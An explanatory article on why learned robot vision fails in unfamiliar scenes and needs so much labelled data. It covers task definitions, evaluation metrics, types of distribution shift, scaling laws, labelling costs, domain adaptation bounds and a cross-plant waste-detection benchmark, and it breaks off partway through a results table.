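# Why learned robot vision fails in unfamiliar scenes and needs so much labelled data

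## What a robot's vision has to work out, and how it is scored

Robot vision is the software that turns a robot's camera images into information the robot can act on: which objects are present, where each one is, which way it faces and how far away the surrounding surfaces are. Engineers used to write much of this software as explicit rules, but now they mostly train it. They give a neural network many example images with the correct answers, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs are close to those answers. Each correct answer is called a label, and it can come from a person, a sensor or other software.

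Models trained this way can be very accurate on images that resemble their training examples but much less accurate on other images. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Data from the training conditions are called in-distribution, and data from other conditions are called out-of-distribution.

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a mug from a table that also holds a second mug, a bowl, a laptop and some papers. The software typically has to solve four problems before the arm moves.

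### From an image to a mug the robot can pick up

The first task is object detection, which takes a colour image and returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class name such as "mug" and a confidence score. Labels take the same form without the confidence score, giving four numbers for the rectangle and a class name for every object in the picture. A closed-set detector can report only the classes its builders fixed at training time, while an open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever class a text prompt names. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) presents one of the best-known collections of such labels, in which crowd workers marked 2.5 million objects in 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Datasets differ in how they box partly hidden objects. If a bowl hides half a mug, in some datasets the rectangle surrounds only the visible half, and in others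 it surrounds the whole mug.

A box around a mug also contains some of the table and the gap inside the handle. Segmentation replaces the box with a set of pixels, and it comes in two forms. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel in an image, so its label must also give a class for every pixel. It suits uncountable regions such as grass, sky or road, which *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) calls "stuff", as opposed to countable "things" such as people and tools. It does not separate objects of the same class, so two touching mugs become a single region. Instance segmentation outputs one mask per object, with a class and a confidence, and its label is an outline of each object. The robot needs the instance mask to pick up one mug and leave the other.

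The robot cannot tell from the mask alone where to close its gripper. It also needs the mug's 6D pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation, relative to the camera. The input is a colour image, often with a depth image, and usually a 3D model of the object. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025), the report on a public competition in this task, represents the output as a matrix [R | t], where R is a rotation and t a translation. A point p on the handle, given in the mug's own coordinates, is at Rp + t in the camera's coordinates. The label is the true R and t.

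Last, the arm has to reach the mug without hitting the laptop. Depth estimation outputs a distance for every pixel in an image. The label is a map of true distances, normally from a depth camera, a laser scanner or rendering software, since nobody can judge them by eye. Scene reconstruction joins such maps into a 3D model of the surroundings. The model in *Depth Anything 3* (2025) accepts a single image, several views or a video. For each image, it predicts a depth map and a ray map, which records the line of sight through each pixel. Moving from the camera along each line of sight by the predicted depth gives a 3D point per pixel. The points from all the images form a cloud that the robot can use to plan its path.

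### Training, and the assumption behind the test score

All four tasks can use the same recipe, supervised training. Engineers collect images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ and set some of the pairs aside as a test set. They run the model f on a small batch of the remaining images and compute a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the labels. For a detector the loss might add up the distance between box corners and a penalty for wrong class names. The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The quantity it drives down is the average

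(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

At the end the engineers run the model on the test set, which played no part in the fitting, and publish that score.

The measure that matters is the average loss over every image the robot will ever meet. Nobody has all those images, so the average over the training examples serves as a practical substitute, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains. The substitution works if the training examples, the test set and the images in use all come from the same source. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, call that assumption "often unrealistic".

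A held-out test set from the same source as the training pictures does not show whether a vision system will work in unfamiliar scenes. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on pictures from a game engine. The detector did very well on test pictures from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The test pictures had it too, so the test score could not reveal the problem.

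Randomly splitting video frames into training and test sets can inflate a model's test score, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and almost the same view ends up in both sets. To avoid this, Sarowar and Kim (2026) assigned whole blocks of 50 consecutive frames to one set or the other when they built the grasping benchmark in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*.

### Intersection over union, average precision and mean IoU

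Scoring a detector starts with deciding whether a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Say the true box around the mug is 100 pixels wide and 120 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low. Each box covers 12,000 pixels. They share 80 × 110 = 8,800 pixels and together cover 12,000 + 12,000 − 8,800 = 15,200. The predicted box looks decent to the eye, and its IoU is 8,800 / 15,200, or about 0.58. Masks are scored the same way, with pixel counts in place of rectangle areas.

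Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe how a list of predicted boxes becomes a single score. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. For example, a detector might report five mugs in test images that contain four. Sorted from most to least confident, its reports are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. After two reports, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four, both are 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth mug, so recall stays at 0.75. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is about 0.69 here. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

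Many benchmarks, including the one Nguyen and colleagues run, then average again over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and often call the result AP. The box with an IoU of 0.58 would pass at 0.5 and 0.55 and fail at the other eight. So a middling AP can mean missed objects or boxes that fit loosely, and the difference may matter a great deal for a robot's task. AP also sums over every possible confidence cut-off, whereas a working robot has to use one.

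Semantic segmentation has no confidence-ranked list, so its usual score is mean IoU (mIoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it, and mIoU is the average over classes. Because every class counts equally, a mug filling one per cent of the image matters as much as the table. But mIoU is calculated from pixels, not objects, so a few dozen pixels wrongly labelled as an obstacle barely lower it, even though they can make a robot arm stop. Kirillov and colleagues compared two competition entries on a dataset of everyday scenes, with mIoU of 32.3 and 30.6. On a score based on whole regions they were much further apart, at 27.4 and 19.3, because the weaker entry had scattered small patches of absent classes across its images.

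Pose needs a different measure. A common test places the object's 3D model at the estimated pose and at the true pose, measures the average distance between corresponding surface points, and accepts the estimate if this distance is below a tenth of the object's diameter. For a mug 12 centimetres across, the limit is 12 millimetres. The competition of Nguyen and colleagues uses several error measures, one of which treats poses as equal when the visible part of the object cannot distinguish them, as when a mug's handle is hidden behind it. Average recall is the share of objects with an acceptable pose, averaged over several tolerances.

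### What can change between training and use

New data can differ from the training data in several ways, which call for different remedies. Here, p(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y | x) is the chance that label y is right for image x.

The appearance of a scene can change while the correct labels stay the same. When a delivery robot trained on clear days meets fog, a parked car is still a car, but its edges have lost contrast. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. In principle, engineers can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training image by its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one, so that images resembling the new conditions count more. But as Dive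 into Deep Learning points out, this fails for images that had no chance of appearing in training, because their weight becomes infinite. Reweighting therefore cannot make up for a training set that has no foggy images.

Class frequencies can change too. A robot trained on equal numbers of mugs and bowls may work in a household with twenty mugs and one bowl. Sinha and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Each object looks as it did before, and only the class frequencies, p(y), have changed. This kind of change, called label shift, is the easiest to handle because engineers can estimate the new frequencies without new labels. They use old data to measure how often the model predicts each class for objects of each true class, and put those rates in a matrix C. They then average the model's outputs in the new setting to get a vector μ, and solve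 C·p = μ for the new frequencies p. The method needs a reasonably accurate model and a new setting with no new classes.

In concept shift the meaning of a label changes, so the same image has a different right answer. The textbook's example is the regional names for soft drinks in the United States. Datasets also differ in how they label kitchen appliances. *Simple multi-dataset detection* (2021) describes an automatic method for merging the class lists of three large detection datasets. The method kept their three "oven" classes separate because the datasets use the word for different things. *The Missing Link* (2022) reports a similar problem with "stove" in one dataset and "oven" in another, which usually, but not always, cover the same appliances. A robot trained on one convention and tested on another will lose marks for answers that were correct under the first.

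A scene can also contain classes that training never included. A closed-set detector trained only on mugs, bowls and plates has no correct output for a teapot. It can miss the teapot or label it a mug. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift. The terminology is not settled, so it is safer to check what changed than to rely on the name. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) classifies new classes as concept shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a new class as an example of label shift.

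Finally, the sensor or the viewpoint can change while the table stays the same. *SenseShift6D* (2025) tests pose estimators under different camera and depth-sensor settings. For a tube of crisps, the same GigaPose model had an average recall, on a surface-distance measure, of 68.0 with the baseline settings and 95.3 with settings picked in hindsight. Most sensor changes are a form of covariate shift, but some also change the correct answer for the same pixels. With a longer lens, a mug fills more of the picture, so a depth model trained with the old lens will place it too close.

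A new home can bring all five at once. Some failures involve no shift. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can do badly on a rare input because its finite training set contained too few similar examples.

### How a vision error becomes a dropped mug

Because the four tasks use one another's output, an error in one can cause errors in the others. *MR6D* (2025), a benchmark for mobile robots, tested the pose estimator FoundationPose with both true object masks and masks from a segmentation model. Segmentation errors cut its average recall by nearly half, from 0.346 to 0.184.

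To grasp a mug, the robot computes where to put its gripper by chaining three transformations: the camera's pose in the room, the mug's pose relative to the camera, and the gripper's pose relative to the mug. If the mug's estimated position is a centimetre off, so is the gripper's. Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, measured the effect of such errors in a physics simulator, with 21 household objects, nine grippers and almost 19 million grasps. They took grasps that succeed when the pose is perfect and aimed them using estimated poses, leaving the object in its true position. With FoundationPose, 89.9% of the grasps still worked. With MegaPose, another estimator, 59.4% did, and far more of the failures were fingers closing on nothing or an object slipping out.

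Errors in 3D position predicted these failures well, but rotation errors and errors measured in the flat image did not. The image measure probably predicted poorly because a mistake along the camera's line of sight barely moves the object's outline in the picture, yet leaves the gripper short of the mug. A large rotation error may be harmless when the object is a plain can.

A pose estimate can score well in 3D and still lead to a failed grasp. Sarowar and Kim used real images and simulated the grasps. FoundationPose passed the one-tenth-of-diameter test on 99.7% of their test scenes, but grasps planned on its estimates succeeded in 79.1%, against 85.6% with the true pose. Only 87.7% of scenes had any workable grasp among the candidates, so 85.6% was close to the maximum. When they instead added random errors of about 5 millimetres per axis to the true pose, success fell to 75.9%, although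 95.1% of the poses still passed the test.

To reduce these failures without changing the vision model, they recorded the estimator's errors on labelled training frames, applied 16 plausible errors to each new estimate, and chose the grasp that succeeded most often across all of them. Success rose to 85.9%, about the same as when the planner was given the true pose. On more cluttered scenes, the method recovered about two thirds of the loss. It needs labelled frames to learn the errors, and both grasping studies relied on simulated contact, so the percentages will not carry over directly to a physical arm.

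Sinha and colleagues argue for judging the whole robot, because a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images matters through its effect on whether the robot still does its job safely. In their drone example, the detector may miss an unfamiliar species of bird far away or a tree close by. A detection score can count these misses equally, but missing the tree is much more likely to cause a crash. Timing also matters. If the detector fails on one frame in twenty at random, the drone has many more chances to detect an obstacle, but a detector that fails at night may miss the obstacle in frame after frame until the drone hits it.

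This view allows more possible repairs. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a program that watches for signs that a model's output is unreliable, and a fallback for when the monitor raises an alarm. The arm at the table could leave an unfamiliar object alone instead of dropping it. The drone could land, although Sinha and colleagues add that someone must then make sure it does not land on a busy road. A monitor that reacted to every odd-looking image would be of little use, because most oddities do not endanger the task.

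The robot's design also determines what engineers can measure. The drone is modular, with separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control, so engineers can inspect the bounding boxes and find which stage went wrong. The household arm is end-to-end, meaning a single network takes in camera images and outputs movements. The network need not produce a box, mask or pose along the way, so the natural score is how often the arm delivers the mug.

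## Why learned vision needs many labels and may fail in new places

The drone with separate stages and the arm with a single network both learn from examples, so their builders have to decide how many to collect. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how much extra examples improve accuracy. For images, they used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to train classifiers, which assign one class to a whole picture. Their training sets ranged from one to 800 images per class. They searched for the best network at each size and tested all the selected networks on the same held-out images.

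### Halving the error takes about ten times the data

Beyond the smallest training sets, the error fell along a power law:

error = a · n⁻ᵇ.

Here n is the number of training images, a is a constant that depends on the task and the model, and b sets how steeply the error falls. The value of b was 0.309 for the share of images on which the classifier's top answer was wrong.

Halving the error requires multiplying n by 2^(1/b), which is about 10 when b = 0.3. A classifier that gets 20% of images wrong after training on 100,000 labelled examples would then need about a million to reach 10%, and about ten million to reach 5%. Earlier theory had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so that halving the error would take four times or twice the data. Hestness and colleagues found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, images and speech. At 0.07, halving the error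 takes about 20,000 times the data. Better network designs lowered a but left b roughly unchanged.

The power law holds only in the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough images, the error should stop falling because some labels are wrong and some images are ambiguous, but Hestness and colleagues did not reach that point on any real task.

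It is less clear why the exponents are so small. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) presents a toy model of learning that can produce any positive exponent. Uneven data alone can make a curve shallow. A program that memorizes every kind of object in its training set fails on the kinds that are missing, and if the world contains very many rare kinds, some will still be missing after millions of images.

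### Rare classes and the price of a label

A few object classes are very common and most are rare, a pattern called a long tail. If a class appears in one image in 100,000, engineers need about 10 million randomly chosen images to get 100 examples of it. They can find examples faster by searching for the object by name, but only if they know in advance that they will need it.

Dataset builders often leave out rare classes of object. When Lin and colleagues chose the classes for COCO, they dropped those for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. In SUN, an older collection, they counted 20,213 labelled walls but only 276 floor lamps. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, labelled street scenes with 30 classes but excluded the rarest from their benchmark, leaving 19. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak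 evidence that a robot will recognise objects it seldom meets.

People then have to label the images. In the Cityscapes dataset, they outlined nearly everything in 5,000 images, and each image took more than 1.5 hours on average, including quality control. The total is at least 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. When two people labelled the same 30 images, they gave 96% of the pixels the same class, so even careful labellers disagree on some pixels.

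COCO's outlines were much quicker to draw, at about 22 hours per 1,000, or 80 seconds each. At that rate, its 2.5 million outlines took 55,000 hours. Workers had already spent about 20,000 hours identifying the classes in each picture and 10,000 marking every object. The total of 85,000 hours is more than 40 years of full-time work, excluding the time three to five further workers spent checking each outline.

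If a street-scene model followed the same learning curve as the ImageNet classifiers, halving its error would take 50,000 Cityscapes-style images and 75,000 hours of labelling. Harder pictures also take longer to label. Labelling the 2,500 images in *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset built for difficult viewing conditions, took 11,827 hours, an average of 4.7 hours each. The easiest took about three hours and the hardest 8 hours 40 minutes.

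Rougher labels take less time to make. Cordts and colleagues had annotators outline another 20,000 images coarsely, in under seven minutes each. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) assumes seven seconds to draw a box and one second to tag a picture with a class name. At those rates a Cityscapes image takes three minutes instead of 90, though the model then has to infer the outlines. For *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators labelled streets in 3D instead of picture by picture. A batch of about 240 frames took three hours, or 45 seconds per frame. People can also correct labels that a model has proposed, as the section on segmentation discusses.

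Sensors can label distances without human work, wherever the robot goes. Ho (2025), in *Flexible Perception for High-Performance Robot Navigation*, describes ALTER, a system that uses a laser scanner to label new surroundings and then retrains itself on them. This works best for labels that follow from geometry, because a scanner cannot provide the names of objects, such as "mug".

Rendering software can give an exact class, outline, pose and distance for every pixel because it placed the objects. *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) counts such labels as free. But somebody still has to build the virtual scenes, and the rendered images differ from real ones, as work on the roadside detector trained in a game engine showed.

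### A limit on the error in a new place

The learning curve describes new images from the old source. For a new source, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error, for tasks with two possible answers. Consider a model that decides whether a picture contains a car. It learned from clear-day pictures, the source domain, and will work in fog, the target domain. For any such model h,

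target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the disagreement between two models can change from one domain to the other. Any two models of the same type, such as two copies of one network with different parameters, give different answers on some fraction of clear pictures and some fraction of foggy ones. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all possible pairs of models, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint model's error rates on clear and foggy pictures, where the best joint model is the one that makes this sum smallest. The full theorem also has a term for the uncertainty in estimating d from a limited number of pictures.

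The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. Whenever h is wrong about a foggy picture, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the models' rate of disagreement in fog. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on clear pictures. On clear pictures they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

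Suppose h is wrong on 5% of clear pictures. The model with the lowest combined error is wrong on 2% of clear pictures and 4% of foggy ones, so λ is 0.06. The pair of models whose rate of disagreement changes most between clear and foggy pictures disagrees on 10% of clear pictures and 40% of foggy ones, so ½d is 0.30. The bound is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.41, so h will be wrong on at most 41% of foggy pictures. Its real error might be 8%, but a 41% limit is too high to justify approving a car that uses it.

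For neural networks the bound is usually looser still. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimated divergence. A modern network can tell foggy photographs from clear ones almost perfectly, even if every car in them remains easy to see. That pushes ½d close to 1, and the bound becomes vacuous, meaning it guarantees only that the error will not exceed 100%. Engineers also cannot calculate λ without labels from the new place, which they don't have when they need the bound.

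Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, checked whether later theory had solved this. They listed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. They then calculated four, on handwritten digits and X-rays, under deliberately favourable conditions. All four were vacuous in their standard form. Some became useful when the researchers used part of the training data to pick a better starting point for the calculation. But the tightest bound they could estimate requires that every target image could also have appeared in the source, and fog breaks that condition just as it breaks reweighting.

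A newer approach replaces the worst possible pair of models with one deliberately chosen opponent. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) keep the robot's model fixed and train a second model to agree with it on source images but disagree with it as often as possible on unlabelled target images. The resulting bounds are well below 100%. They are only "almost" provable because they rely on an unproven condition, which held in practically all the tests. Marchant (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the usual ways of training the opponent can fail to find the largest disagreement, which makes the bound too low. Marchant's proposed replacement gave more accurate estimates in tests. For now, these methods are better suited to warning engineers about a bad location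 than to certifying a good one.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give an example of how two models can agree in one domain and disagree in another. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to tell them apart by position.

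A rule based on shape and a rule based on position give the same answer on every training image. On the rearranged images they disagree about half the time, so ½d is at least 0.5. λ is zero because the shape rule is right on both sets of images, but the training images provide no basis for choosing it over the position rule.

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on held-out images from the training source but fails when conditions change. One common shortcut is relying on the background. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, and some classifiers that recognize cows in fields fail to recognize them on a beach. Others have labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another shortcut is relying on surface texture. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, despite its cat-shaped outline. Texture is usually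 enough to identify an animal in ordinary photographs, so learning to use shape as well does little to reduce training error. A mug detector could fail in the same ways if all its training mugs stood on wooden tables or had the same glaze.

Collecting more of the same pictures does not help much, because the cows in them still stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets contain many shortcuts. If engineers notice the link between cows and grass, they can break it by collecting pictures of cows on beaches. They can sometimes also choose a network that cannot use the shortcut. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, would not have learned the position rule for stars and moons.

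### Models with equal test scores can differ in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained in the same way often fail in different ways. Shortcuts in the training data alone would not explain these differences. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

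On ordinary test images, the copies had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies also made different mistakes. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in unusual positions, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same classes.

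D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different models do equally well on the training data and the test, and which one the engineers get depends on chance. Among these models, the score on ordinary images was a poor guide to the score on corrupted ones, so a team that deploys the top scorer may have picked one of the worst for dirty lenses. The remedy is to test the candidates under the conditions that matter before choosing one.

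Still, underspecification explains the differences between copies better than it explains why they all did worse on the pixelated images. Every copy lost more than 45 points on those images, and the differences between copies were small by comparison.

The same problem can arise with a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the final training stage. The models' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

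### New test sets for old models

In 2019 two groups measured how much accuracy ImageNet classifiers lose on new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to keep everything but the photographs the same. They collected 10,000 new images, now called ImageNetV2, from the same photo-sharing site as the originals and from a similar period. They gave crowd workers the same labelling instructions and matched the mix of subjects within each class. Then they tested existing models covering about a decade of research.

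Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models. The best went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that had started the boom in deep learning, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Years of tuning models to the old test set could not explain the fall, since the newest models should then have lost the most. They tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. Chance could not explain the fall either, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point in either direction.

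Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder than the original ones. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to the original level. A small difference in how people filter photographs was therefore enough to lower a model's accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

Small differences in light can matter as well. Cordts and colleagues recorded street scenes, avoiding heavy rain and snow, and split them by season and temperature. A segmentation network scored 4.5 points higher on the cold-weather images than on the whole test set, which they suspect was due to the softer light of cloudy days.

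Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately made much larger changes. For *ObjectNet* they photographed objects with randomized backgrounds, rotations and camera angles, so that a model could not rely on cues such as a chair usually being upright. Models' performance was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the collection is also biased, because it contains only movable indoor objects that many people own. Such objects are quite a good sample of what a household robot has to pick up, though they represent the wider visual world poorly.

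The steady ranking in the ImageNet replication turned out to be part of a wider pattern. Recht and colleagues could predict a model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones with a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 80% on the old images would get about 69% on the new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly close relationships in satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic test of object pose. The relationships held across network designs, training lengths and amounts of training data, but were weaker for some artificial image corruptions and a set of tissue images.

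This is consistent with the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that ordinary and corrupted scores had almost no relationship across 50 copies. Those copies had nearly identical ordinary scores, so there was hardly any range over which a line could appear. When a line fits models with accuracies from 20% to 80%, a model with a much higher ordinary score will probably also do better in the new place, but the line is little use for choosing among models with nearly equal scores. Engineers also have to measure the line separately for each kind of shift, which takes labelled images from the new conditions.

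*Data Curation Matters* (2025) still describes the straight line as a common pattern in computer vision, but recent work has narrowed what engineers can conclude from it. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people on increasingly distorted images. The models were usually more accurate than people on images close to the familiar ones, and both lost accuracy in broadly the same way as the distortion grew. With moderate distortion, though, people's mistakes matched other people's better than they matched the models'. Someone watching a robot's camera feed may therefore misjudge which scenes will cause it to make mistakes.

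A high test score also doesn't guarantee that a system can recognize unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested methods for detecting such inputs on 56 classifiers. The methods worked better as classifier accuracy rose to about 76%, then worse as it rose further. Switching to a more accurate model could therefore reduce the reliability of the runtime monitors that Sinha and colleagues recommend.

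A model's confidence can mislead too. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of ways to predict accuracy without labels, found that confidence and accuracy diverged on two datasets that differed from the training data. Agreement among several models was a better predictor, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 between predicted and actual performance. An engineer with unlabelled pictures from a new site could use this agreement to estimate which model will do best there before paying for labels.

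### Does broad pre-training solve the problem?

Many of these results come from models trained only on ImageNet. Engineers now usually start with a model already trained on a far larger and more varied collection of images, and adapt it to their task. If that collection includes fog, beaches and thousands of kitchens, far fewer places will be new to the model, and it will need fewer labels for each.

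There is good evidence that training on more data helps a classifier handle unfamiliar images. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, which was trained on the JFT-300M dataset before ImageNet. It scored 52% on ObjectNet, against 26% for ResNet-50, and 56% on heavily pixelated images, against 20%. BiT's network was also larger, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the extra data. BiT still scored 34 points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary images, where its accuracy was 86%.

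Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, interpret such gains less optimistically. They studied models including CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures and can then sort new pictures into any classes a user names. People often call this zero-shot recognition because nobody trained the model for those particular classes. But the captioned pictures may well have included the same kinds of objects, and Udandarao and colleagues counted how often they did.

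The researchers listed 4,029 concepts, most of them objects, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they searched the training pictures' captions for the word and used an image-tagging model to detect the concept in the pictures, counting only pictures in which both matched. They did this for training collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures. Accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its count, so each tenfold increase in examples added the same number of percentage points. If a tenfold increase added ten points, raising accuracy on a concept from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many pictures of it.

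Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a training collection of 200 million. A model trained on the rest was substantially less accurate, but it still did better on common concepts than on rare ones, so near-copies of the test pictures probably don't fully explain the difference. Rare things may also be harder to recognize, as a wormsnake is harder to tell from other snakes than a dog is from a cat. The best evidence against that explanation comes from models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with a different mix of concepts, where frequency still predicted accuracy. Neither check completely rules out the possibility that rare things are harder to recognize.

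Adding more ordinary web pictures will not quickly fix the shortage of examples of rare concepts. Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training collections, and mostly the same ones were rare in each. To test how this affects accuracy, Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. The gap was narrowing among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. Pre-training therefore reduces the problem, and bigger models reduce it further, but a robot that handles unusual objects will probably still need examples of them.

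Rarity cannot explain every failure, because models also fail on common things. A robot may miss a mug that is lying on its side behind a laptop, even though mugs are very common in photographs. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. Its roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions covered familiar kinds of object that either had little to do with the rest of the scene or had an unusual form. Both open and commercial models did notably worse on these than on ordinary examples. Some of that drop comes from how the researchers chose the objects, since they picked ones that other image-and-text models matched poorly with their names. But the drop also shows that different models have trouble with some of the same objects.

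## Object detection: moving a waste-sorting system to another plant

The belt in a waste-sorting plant carries familiar objects in unusual forms, such as crushed bottles, torn bags and wet boxes lying on top of one another. A camera films the belt, a detector draws bounding boxes around the items worth removing, and a robot arm picks them out. The detector is usually trained on pictures from one plant. Its owner may want to use it at a second plant, where the belt, the camera and the waste are different.

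*WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a move. It combined six public datasets that researchers had almost always used one at a time. Three show conveyor belts in different plants. *SortWaste* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) shows mixed municipal waste in Portugal. ZeroWaste-f, the fully labelled part of *ZeroWaste Dataset* (Bashkirova, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2021), shows a paper line in Massachusetts. WaRP-D, from *Hierarchical waste detection with weakly supervised segmentation in images from recycling plants* (Yudin, Zakharenko and colleagues, 2024), contains labelled images of bottles, cans, cartons and other packaging on a recycling plant's belt. The other three datasets show outdoor litter (TACO), rubbish seen from drones (UAVVaste) and debris floating on inland water (IWHR-Floater).

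The original datasets have between one and 60 classes, so Bekhouche and colleagues converted their labels for two shared tasks. In the first, a detector only has to find waste. In the second, it also has to name the material as plastic, paper or cardboard, metal, glass, or other. The drone and water datasets don't record materials, so they appear only in the first task.

There were five kinds of test. The in-domain score comes from training and testing a detector on the same dataset. In the pairwise test, each of those detectors ran unchanged on every other dataset. In the held-out test, a detector was trained on all but one of the datasets and then run on the one left out. The zero-shot test used general models without training them on any of the six datasets. In few-shot fine-tuning, an existing model was trained further on a small number of labelled images from the new place (10, 50 or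 100).

Most of the tests used three closed-set detectors. YOLO26-s is small and fast. Faster R-CNN is an older design that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. RF-DETR-small builds on DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a very large image collection, and its developers report strong results on RF100-VL, a benchmark of 100 varied detection datasets. All scores below are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

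### How much accuracy survives the move

YOLO26-s averaged 0.692 on the datasets it had trained on and 0.173 on the others when it only had to find waste, so it kept 25% of its accuracy. When it also had to name materials, its average fell from 0.416 to 0.076, so it kept 18%. Faster R-CNN kept 38% and 20% on the two tasks. RF-DETR-small kept the most, at 48% and 29%.

The detectors did only slightly better when moved from one conveyor plant to another than when moved to or from another kind of scene, such as a riverbank. YOLO26-s averaged 0.221 between conveyor plants and 0.162 in the other moves. RF-DETR-small averaged 0.377 and 0.368.

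Some datasets were far harder to move to than others. The table gives the held-out results of YOLO26-s for two of the conveyor datasets.

| Test dataset and task | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other datasets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaRP-D, naming materials | 0.564 | 0.086 | 15% |
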